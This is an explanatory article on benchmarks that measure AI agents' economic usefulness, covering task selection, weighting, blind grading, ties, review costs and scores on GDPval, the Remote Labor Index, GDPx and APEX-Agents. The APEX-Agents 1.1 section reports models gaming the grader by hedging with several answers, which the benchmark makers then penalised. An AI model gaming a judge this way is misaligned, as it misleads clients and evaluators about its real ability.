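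GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched at the start of November 2026, selects tasks for both expected value and difficulty. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialist companies and cover 11 fields where its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also say they want the tasks to be very hard, and they mention tasks that the strongest models solve less than 20% of the time.

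Such a filter partly determines the result. If developers keep only tasks that a model usually fails, that model will score low even if it is good at ordinary work in the field. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

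| Benchmark | What the rule favours | Size | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | Tasks workers want to hand over, in occupations with high total wages | 130 tasks, 35 occupations | 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Checkable computer work from every field | 122 public tasks, 55 fields | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest group at launch | Tasks that most agents fail | 38 tasks | 2.6% (one task), four systems, June 2026 |
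| GDPx | Very hard tasks in fields where AI is expected to pay first | 206 tasks, 11 fields | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

### The argument against sampling by GDP

Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or the O*NET list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models are worth their cost, and they say many tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. They therefore leave out government, real estate and insurance.

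Their stated goal of tracking the progress of the best models is a reason to choose hard tasks, since a task that every model passes can't show which model is better. But insurance has hard tasks too. The case for leaving out whole industries depends on the revenue forecast, and a benchmark without those industries can't show whether the forecast is wrong about them.

The published scores allow a rough test using seven models that appear on the launch leaderboards of both SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* and Agents' Last Exam v1.1. Agents' Last Exam uses the occupational classification that Kan and colleagues reject.

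| Model | GDPx | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.3% | 40.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 6.8% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 36.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.7% | 26.2% |

The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order except for the top two, which are separated by about two tasks on GDPx and three on Agents' Last Exam. Sampling from the occupational classification therefore worked about as well for ranking models as choosing the most lucrative fields, though GDPx leaves more room for future models to improve.

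For estimating how much work AI could automate, price is instead a reason to include tasks that don't justify an expensive model. A cheap model may already do them well enough, and employers could automate them first. GDPx leaves them out by design. A sample based on GDP comes closer to answering this question, although GDP is an imperfect guide to work. For example, much of real estate's share of GDP is rent, including the rent that statisticians estimate for people who own their homes, and very little of that rent comes from anyone's labour.

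### Weighting the same scores

Researchers must decide how much each score counts. A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The *JobBench* site gives scores by occupation, so we can see how the choice of weights affects the average. The table below combines real scores for two models with an invented town of 100 workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay | GPT-5.4 (Codex) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
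|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 50 | $40,000 | 72 | 30 |
| Customer service representatives | 30 | $40,000 | 21 | 50 |
| Lawyers | 5 | $160,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Financial managers | 15 | $160,000 | 14 | 59 |

With equal weights, GPT-5.4 averages (72 + 21 + 50 + 14) / 4 = 39.3. With employment weights, secretaries count for half, and the average is 0.50 × 72 + 0.30 × 21 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.15 × 14 = 46.9. Wage weights are each occupation's share of the town's $6.4 million payroll. Secretaries earn 31% of that and financial managers 38%, and GPT-5.4's average falls to 37.9.

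| Weighting | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| By employment | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| By wages | 37.9 | 44.0 |

Sonnet 4.6 leads with equal weights and with wage weights, while GPT-5.4 leads with employment weights. Employment weights give the expected score for the occupation of a randomly chosen worker, wage weights give it for the occupation that earns a randomly chosen dollar of pay, and equal weights give it for an occupation chosen at random from the list. I chose four occupations where the models differ sharply, so the choice of weights changes the comparison more than usual.

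 On the full set of 35 occupations, GPT-5.4 averages 38.9 when every task counts equally and 38.3 when every occupation does.

Some benchmark makers build the weights into the score. In $OneMillion-Bench, Li and colleagues price each of the 400 tasks by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage, then report the share of the total value that a model delivers. A long, well-paid task can count for as much as dozens of short ones. Excluding a field gives it a weight of zero. Kan and colleagues publish a second GDPx leaderboard without cybersecurity, biology and alignment because safety filters block some answers in those fields, and they consider either version defensible.

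Unequal weights also make an average depend on fewer results. A standard approximation for the effective number of scores is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the town's employment weights, that is 1 / (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.05² + 0.15²), or about 2.7 scores instead of four. JobBench has few tasks per occupation, with 65 tasks for 35 occupations in the harder set. Across 18 models, the scores for lawyers take only five values (0, 13, 25, 38 and 50), which suggests a single task with a handful of graded points. In the town, one or two secretarial tasks would carry half the weight in each model's average.

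## Comparing AI output with a professional's work

After choosing tasks, researchers have to decide whether an AI system has done them well. Two good professionals would produce different versions of a lease, a sales presentation or a floor plan, so there is no single right answer to check against, as there is for a calculation. Researchers can instead have a professional do the same task and ask people to compare the two results.

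Two benchmarks have made this method prominent. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI followed with the Remote Labor Index in October. In February 2026, the best AI systems scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

### From nine sectors to 1,320 tasks

To select occupations for *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except in retail trade, which yielded only four. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, after weighting by the survey ratings. Together, the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

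Under its 60% rule, GDPval includes registered nurses, pharmacists and recreation workers, who do much of their work in person. It tests only the work they do on a computer, so a nursing task may involve writing a care plan but never carrying it out.

OpenAI then recruited people from each occupation to write the tasks. It accepted about one applicant in ten and required at least four years of experience; those accepted averaged 14. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work product that the expert made in response. At least three people reviewed every task, and it was revised until another member of the occupation could complete it from the information supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the results below come from these.

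A poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reproduces one of these tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for reserving the cottages where new members stay while they buy or build a home. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots. The concierge must turn them into a branded PDF that colleagues can follow in print or on screen. The assignment is realistic, but most of the work is arranging and formatting because the files already contain the steps.

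Five tasks are too few to cover an occupation. The published set touches 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%, where 1,470 is presumably the total for the 44 occupations. It covers a larger share of O*NET's general work activities, 26 of the 41.

### What the graders do

The graders are other professionals from the same occupation. Each grader receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled work products, then ranks the products and explains the ranking in writing. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

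The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style alone, because editing it would have changed the work they were testing.

Professionals also disagree about what good work is. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They then compared the scores of graders who judged the same work and found 71% agreement on average. Two graders who picked winners at random would agree about half the time, so the graders share some standards but still often disagree. OpenAI also trained an AI judge to grade models' work, and it agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

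### Launch results

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in September 2025. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons (the win-or-tie rate). GPT-5 scored about 39%, o3 35%, o4-mini 29% and GPT-4o, released in the spring of 2024, about 12%. The first version of the paper described the top result as "just over half the tasks". Patwardhan and colleagues corrected this to "just under half" in the version for a 2026 conference.

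Results varied widely by sector and occupation. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models came close to parity with the professionals, while in some other sectors every model did poorly. However, each occupation's result rests on only five tasks. Nine comparisons per task reduce the noise from individual graders and attempts, but not the uncertainty about how a model would do on the occupation's other tasks.

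The type of file mattered even more than the sector for some models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the win rates from one of the paper's charts:

| Format of the work product | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | not given |
| PowerPoint | 48% | not given |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

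These results are surprising because language models produce text more easily than anything else. The Decoder suspects that neat layout sways graders, and that models lose this advantage when the work is plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that tasks ending in plain text come from different occupations and may be harder for models. Separating the two explanations would require giving graders the same content in two formats.

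Graders explained in writing why models lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file in 7.8% of all its attempts and Grok 4 in 6.0%, compared with less than 2% for Claude and GPT-5. Graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of attempts for every model, but the true rate may be higher because this counts only the errors they noticed and mentioned.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review the cases GPT-5 had lost. They rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of these cases, including about 3% where it was catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's. In the remaining half or so, its work was acceptable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, these ratings imply that around 18% of all its output was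 unfit for use, including about 2% that was dangerous.

### Counting wins and counting ties

A win-or-tie rate counts wins and ties together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which announced a model released that December, also gives the share of clear wins, so readers can calculate the shares of ties and losses by subtraction.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
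| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

The win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 18 points coming from ties and 14 from wins. A model that has caught up with professionals should tie with them more often, but a sixfold increase in ties is large, and a change in how the graders worked could also have contributed. Counting ties also narrows GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking from 10 points to 3.

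Whether to count ties depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether AI could replace a professional's document should count them, because equal work is good enough. In some tasks, such as filling in a standard quotation, the professional's version may leave little room for improvement, so even an excellent model would mostly tie. Someone who wants to know whether the model is better than a professional should compare its wins with its losses.

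The share of ties also affects which win-or-tie rate means parity with the professionals, though people often assume it is 50%. If 21% of comparisons ended in a tie, as they did for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win half of the other 79%, so its win-or-tie rate would be 60.5%. If ties were as rare as they were for GPT-5, the same model would score 51.7%. OpenAI also reports a "no ties" score, which is 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That is close to the 60.4% that results from counting each tie as half a win, and on such a scale 50% is parity.

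### The cost of checking

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that models can complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It adds that these figures cover only computing time and fees, and leave out the human work of checking the output and fitting it into a business.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens when a professional does check it. In their simplest case, the professional gives the task to the model once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

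T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the time the review takes, H the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w the probability that the model's work is good enough. The professional always spends R on the review, and spends H as well whenever the model fails.

For GPT-5, the averages over the 220 tasks are:

- H = 404 minutes, as reported by the experts and checked by reviewers
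- R = 109 minutes, the time that graders took over a task they had not seen before
- M = about 4.5 minutes, because the model was 90 times as fast as the professional (404 / 90)
- w = 0.39

The paper defines w as the rate at which the model's work beats the professional's. But the calculation evidently counts ties as successes, because 39% matches GPT-5's win-or-tie rate of 38.8%, not its clear-win rate of 35.5%.

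Then T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes out of 404 and works 1.12 times as fast, compared with 90 times when review and redoing are left out. More than two thirds of the remaining time goes to redoing the tasks the model failed. The same calculation in dollars, with $361 for the professional's time, $86 for the review and about 76 cents for the model, gives $307. That is 1.18 times cheaper than the professional working alone, down from 474 times.

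The professional could also ask the model to try again. A second attempt is needed only if the first one fails, which happens with probability 1 − w, a third only if both fail, with probability (1 − w)², and so on. With up to n attempts before the professional takes over, the expected time becomes

Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As n grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which makes the professional 1.39 times as fast.

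| Model | Win rate used | Model alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The models' speed ranking reverses once review time is included. GPT-4o is the fastest by itself, but it fails so often that using it would have added an hour to the professional's work on each task. A single attempt saves time only if w exceeds (M + R) / H, which is about 28% here.

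Under this formula, even the work of a model that never failed would take 109 minutes to review, so the professional could work at most 3.6 times as fast (404 / 113.5). Once the win rate is high, shortening the review helps more than improving the model. With the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 times if a review still takes 109 minutes, although OpenAI described the model as more than 11 times as fast as a professional.

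Several assumptions probably make the estimated saving too small. The formula includes a complete redo after every loss, although experts called roughly half of GPT-5's losses acceptable. It includes no review of the professional's own work, which a supervisor would often do. The review time comes from graders who had to rank competing versions and explain their choice, which probably takes longer than checking one document. Patwardhan and colleagues add that a professional would improve the prompt after a failed attempt, so later attempts should succeed more often.

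Other assumptions make the saving look larger. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that slips through. It also uses averages, which understate the time spent redoing work because models did worse on the longer GDPval tasks. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on a 2-hour task and 20% of the time on a 12-hour task, the averages of 7 hours and 40% imply 4.2 hours of redoing per task (0.6 × 7). The real figure is (0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 12) / 2, or 5.2 hours. Averages can also make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. If a model always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, trying again wastes time, whatever its average success rate.

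The published averages are not enough to tell which group of errors is larger, but they do show that the model's speed has almost no effect on the result. If GPT-5 had finished instantly, the professional would have saved another four and a half minutes.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started with work that freelancers had already finished. They recruited 358 people through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and collected 550 past projects from them, paying an average of $41 each. They added some digital work from elsewhere, including a few pieces they commissioned. After cleaning and filtering, 240 projects remained, most of which clients had paid for.

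Each project contains the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One brief is for five animations that show off a new pair of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. Another is for a browser game in which players merge falling objects. According to the freelancers, projects took an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

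The researchers organised the projects by Upwork's 64 categories instead of O*NET's tasks, which they found too general to describe a freelance assignment. The final set covers 23 categories. They left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose quality takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. They also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would provide little information.

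That last decision, like GDPx's selection of very hard tasks, biases the score downward as an estimate of how much work AI can do. The index represents only the remote work left after removing a large category in which AI was already strong, although Mazeika and colleagues call it broadly representative of remote work.

The evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, as in GDPval, but the comparison is not blind. The platform shows the professional's work as the reference and the AI's as the alternative, and the training for evaluators covers common failures of AI-generated work. The evaluator takes the position of a reasonable client and chooses one of three answers:

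1. The client would not accept the AI's work, because it meets the brief less well than the reference or is of much lower quality.
2. The client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the reference.
3. The client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the reference's.

Three people evaluate each work product independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third answer. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

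An evaluation takes 11 minutes on average, and evaluators can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with GDPval's 71%, because evaluators agree easily when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Two checks by the researchers provide better evidence for the low scores. They reviewed again every AI work product that evaluators had passed. Two of them also examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found none in which evaluators had wrongly failed the AI. Zero errors in 50 is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the second check rules out a score of 30% but not one of 6%.

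### Why almost every project failed

When the benchmark launched, Manus, an AI agent product, had the highest automation rate at 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The four-project gap between first and last place is weak evidence of which system is better. The researchers therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of AI work products, and converted the results into chess-style ratings, with the professionals set at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411.

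The projects Manus completed were cheaper than most. Their combined price was $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole set, which is about half the percentage of projects Manus completed.

The researchers sorted the evaluators' reasons for about 400 judgments into four groups. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one work product can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI work products | Example |
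|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings built from basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files or the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Many of these are basic errors that a freelancer would notice on opening the file. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when that requires watching an animation, moving around a 3D model or playing a game. The agents succeeded mostly at sound editing, advertisements and logos, report writing, and web charts that they could produce by writing code.

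### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compare the two benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro led GDPval with 74%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the Remote Labor Index with 4%. The gap must come from the tests rather than the choice of models, because GPT-5.2 also scored very differently on the two. GPT-5.2 Thinking had 70.9% on GDPval, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists GPT-5.2 at 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

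| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Usual work product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, images, sound, games |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Median value of a task | $175 | $200 |
| Origin | Experts wrote tasks based on their own work | Freelancers sold finished projects |
| Question for the judge | Which version is better, or are they equal? | Would a client accept this, and is it as good as the reference? |
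| Does the judge know which version is the AI's? | Not officially | Yes |

Differences in the kind of output probably explain most of the gap. Most GDPval tasks consist of research and writing, and a model can build the resulting spreadsheet or slide deck with a few lines of code. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, where all AI models were weaker, and leaves out the writing categories where they were strongest. Brand and Burnham point out that the index emphasizes visual work partly because evaluators have to be able to view the work in a web browser. The index excludes back-end programming, for example, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it there.

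Project length is a less convincing explanation than it seems for the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Longer projects have more parts, and one missing part can make the whole project fail. Success on GDPval did fall as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Many of the extra hours go into details that are slow for a person but not necessarily hard for a machine. The median task prices are also close, although GDPval's are estimates from median wages and the index's are mostly what freelancers reported earning.

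The Remote Labor Index's tasks are more realistic than GDPval's, since clients had paid for most of the projects, but it is less clear that this makes them harder. In both benchmarks, the AI gets no chance to ask a question or revise its work after feedback, but reviewers made sure that the request and files contain everything needed, which helps it. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length by removing hints about where to find data and how to format the result.

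The index also uses a stricter test. Its evaluators must fail any work that a client would refuse, and they know which version came from a machine. A GDPval grader chooses between two versions and may prefer a flawed one because the other is worse.

Tools also held the agents back on the Remote Labor Index. Each agent worked through a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. At launch, the scaffold that let agents operate a desktop stopped them after an hour by default. It ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Another scaffold sent all video work to Google's Veo 3, whose weaknesses, such as garbled lettering, counted against the model under test. GPT-5 completed four projects with one scaffold and two with the other.

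By February, the index's makers had installed more software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. By July 2026 they were giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise drafts, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Both the model and the tools had changed, so the increase can't be credited to either one alone.

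## Tests built from legal, consulting and banking work

Comparing each piece of AI work with a professional's, as in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, takes a lot of experts' time. It takes less of their time to list in advance what a good answer must contain and have a model check each item. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, used this method for *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark released in January 2026 that covers the work of corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment banking analysts. Mercor's earlier test, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), gave models single prompts and no tools. APEX-Agents places the AI in a simulated client project, where it has to find the right files among many irrelevant ones.

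### Building the projects and tasks

Mercor's researchers first asked 227 professionals how they spend their working time. Teams of experts then invented client projects, such as a plan for a wellness company to expand into new countries. One expert played the client, and the others took roles such as partner or analyst. They worked on the project for 5 to 10 days, sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slide decks. The resulting files and messages became a "world". The file-storage company Box helped design realistic folders, and the legal AI company Harvey commented on the law projects.

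The 33 worlds contain an average of 166 files each. An agent can use the project's email, chat, calendar, documents and spreadsheets, and can run code. It has no web access, so that results stay reproducible.

The experts next wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. While writing, they could try a task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then make it harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much less representative of real work this made the tasks. As with GDPx, AI would probably do better on ordinary assignments than the scores suggest.

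For every task, the experts also wrote a model answer and a rubric of 1 to 10 criteria, each either met or not met. They included only criteria that a complete answer must meet. As a check, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch and found small problems in about 10% of them. The researchers fixed these problems, then looked for similar ones in the remaining tasks. The second group of experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, less than the 1.70 hours the original experts had estimated.

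### One task from each profession

A copy of the original dataset on Hugging Face shows what the agents had to do.

In one law task, a car company's supplier wants to use a new round of tariffs to invoke force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from its obligations after events outside its control. The agent has to find the right draft of the supply agreement and decide whether the clause applies. The expected answer is yes, because Section 14 covers any tariff on the products that rises by more than 25%.

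In one consulting task, the agent must find the country where EuroGrid, an electricity grid operator, spent the most on running costs from 2020 to 2024, and then apply a set of staffing rules to the equipment there. The country is Germany, where EuroGrid has 328 people in the four roles covered and needs only 66 under those rules. A consultant who found that a client had five times the staff it needed would probably suspect the data or the rules before telling the client, but the expected answer contains only the figures.

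A banking task uses a discounted cash flow model of Kenvue, a maker of consumer health products. This kind of model values a company by adding up its expected future cash, counting later years for less. The agent has to change two growth rates and report the terminal value, the part of the valuation that covers all the years after the forecast. The only criterion is that the answer states $67,213 million. This criterion tests several steps at once, since a mistake in any of them would change the result.

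Most tasks, like these, end with a short message. Only 58 of the 480 require the agent to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

### From criteria to pass rates

The AI judge was Gemini 3 Flash. For each criterion, it used the task, the agent's answer and a log of any changes the agent had made to files to decide whether the answer met the criterion. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 decisions. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested, so the researchers checked whether it favoured its own answers. It had wrongly passed one of 84 criteria in them, a rate similar to that for the other models' answers.

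An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so an agent that usually meets each one can still fail often. Suppose a task has four independent criteria. An agent that meets each one 80% of the time has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of passing. An agent that meets each one 95% of the time still fails about 19% of its attempts.

Each agent tried every task eight times, and the researchers calculated four measures:

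- Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt meets every criterion.
- Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in eight attempts.
- Pass^8 is the share of tasks that it passes all eight times.
- The mean score is the average share of criteria met, so it gives credit for partly correct work.

The agent that meets each criterion 80% of the time would have a mean score of 80% and a Pass@1 of 41%. A manager who will finish the work anyway may care about the mean score, but one who wants to forward the answer to a client needs Pass@1.

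### Launch results

| Model, January 2026 | Pass@1 | Banking | Consulting | Law | Mean score | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% | 34.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
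| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 30.3% | 32.9% | 4.7% |

The two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored below 5%. The difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant. Scores for single professions are less certain than the overall score because each is based on 160 tasks. Still, GPT-5 passed more than twice as many banking tasks as consulting tasks, so an overall score can hide a large gap between professions.

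If Gemini 3 Flash had a 24% chance of passing each task on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts, it would have passed 89% of tasks at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.76⁸). The actual figure was 36.7%. It failed 63% of the tasks every time, passed 13% every time and had mixed results on the other 23%. Retrying therefore helps with less than a quarter of the tasks, and only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

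Criteria within a task aren't independent either. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of criteria on average, which would give a pass rate of about 2% if every task had four independent criteria. It passed ten times as often, partly because some tasks are easier and 171 of the 480 have only one or two criteria. In a financial model, a single input can also determine whether all the results are right.

Agents did somewhat worse when they had to produce a file, with pass rates 5 to 7 points lower for the three best models. Some of the failures may come from the scaffold. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would have done better writing ordinary code than learning Mercor's many special-purpose tools.

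### What changed in version 1.1

In early July 2026, Mercor noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". The judge had checked only whether the correct answer appeared in the response. An agent that guessed between two readings of a task would be right half the time, but one that reported both would always get credit. Bennett and colleagues compare this to a banker who submits a buyout model with two sets of figures, one based on the median and one on the mean, when the client needs one set.

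Version 1.1, which Mercor released in September, gives no credit for a criterion when the agent hedges in this way, and its instructions warn agents about the rule. The new judge is a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Bennett and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions using hand-labelled answers.

| | Original, January 2026 | Version 1.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Worlds | 33 | 31 |
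| Average criteria per task | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Tasks that end in a file | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| AI judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Several answers to one question | Could earn credit | No credit |
| Repeated attempts reported | Up to 8 | Up to 4 |

The counts for the new version come from *APEX-Agents 1.1*, Mercor's page accompanying the dataset. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had one correct answer. Where the original files were ambiguous, Mercor added the missing information, often in an email or a chat message. It also installed more of the software packages that agents try to use.

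These changes make the old and new scores impossible to compare. When version 1.1 was released, Claude Fable 5.1 led with a Pass@1 of 68.6%, almost three times the best score in January, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since reached 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Models have improved a great deal, but the clearer tasks also raise scores, while the new penalty lowers them. The penalty cut some older models' Pass@1 by more than 20%, but most newer models lost nothing. Measuring the improvement would require running older and newer models on the same version.

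Even two scores from the original version may measure different things. The launch paper ranks models by Pass@1, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a later page about the same version, lists the mean score as its main measure.

The stricter judge also fails more correct answers. On a test set of 354 criteria, it wrongly rejected 8.0% of the answers that met them, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary judge. At the 8.0% rate, an agent that made no mistakes would fail about 28% of tasks with four criteria (1 − 0.92⁴). Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than such an agent would, so the judge probably makes fewer errors on the benchmark as a whole than on the test set.

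Version 1.1 also tests whether an agent looks for instructions that nobody pointed out, because much of the added information is in messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93.1% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%, although the instructions had told them that such information existed. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts.

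The ban on hedging suits banking better than law. A client who asks for a company's value usually wants one figure, but a lawyer who is unsure whether a claim will succeed should say so. One of the original law tasks is to determine whether a company will win its challenge to a tariff, and the only accepted answer is yes. Mercor keeps only questions with a single correct answer, which makes grading more reliable but excludes the open questions that clients often pay lawyers to assess.

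### Mercor's commercial interest

Mercor sells expert-made data to the companies whose models it ranks. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks, including tasks in the style of APEX-Agents. In January, Mercor (2026) reported that training on its data had tripled a model's Pass@1 on corporate law. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive and one of the benchmark's authors, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million to expand this business, which serves AI developers and other large companies.

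Low scores on the benchmark therefore help show AI developers that they need expert data, and rising scores help show that the data works. This does not mean that Mercor graded unfairly, and it has published the tasks, rubrics and testing software so that others can check. A developer may also train its model on tasks from the same network of experts who wrote the test, which is harder to detect. The model could then become better at Mercor's kind of task, which is graded on short factual criteria, than at legal or financial work in general.

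### Lawyers and accountants on the same tests

A pass rate of 24% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a professional would pass. Experts did 96 APEX-Agents tasks from scratch and provided working times, but Mercor did not publish the experts' pass rate. The testing company Vals AI has compared AI products directly with lawyers.

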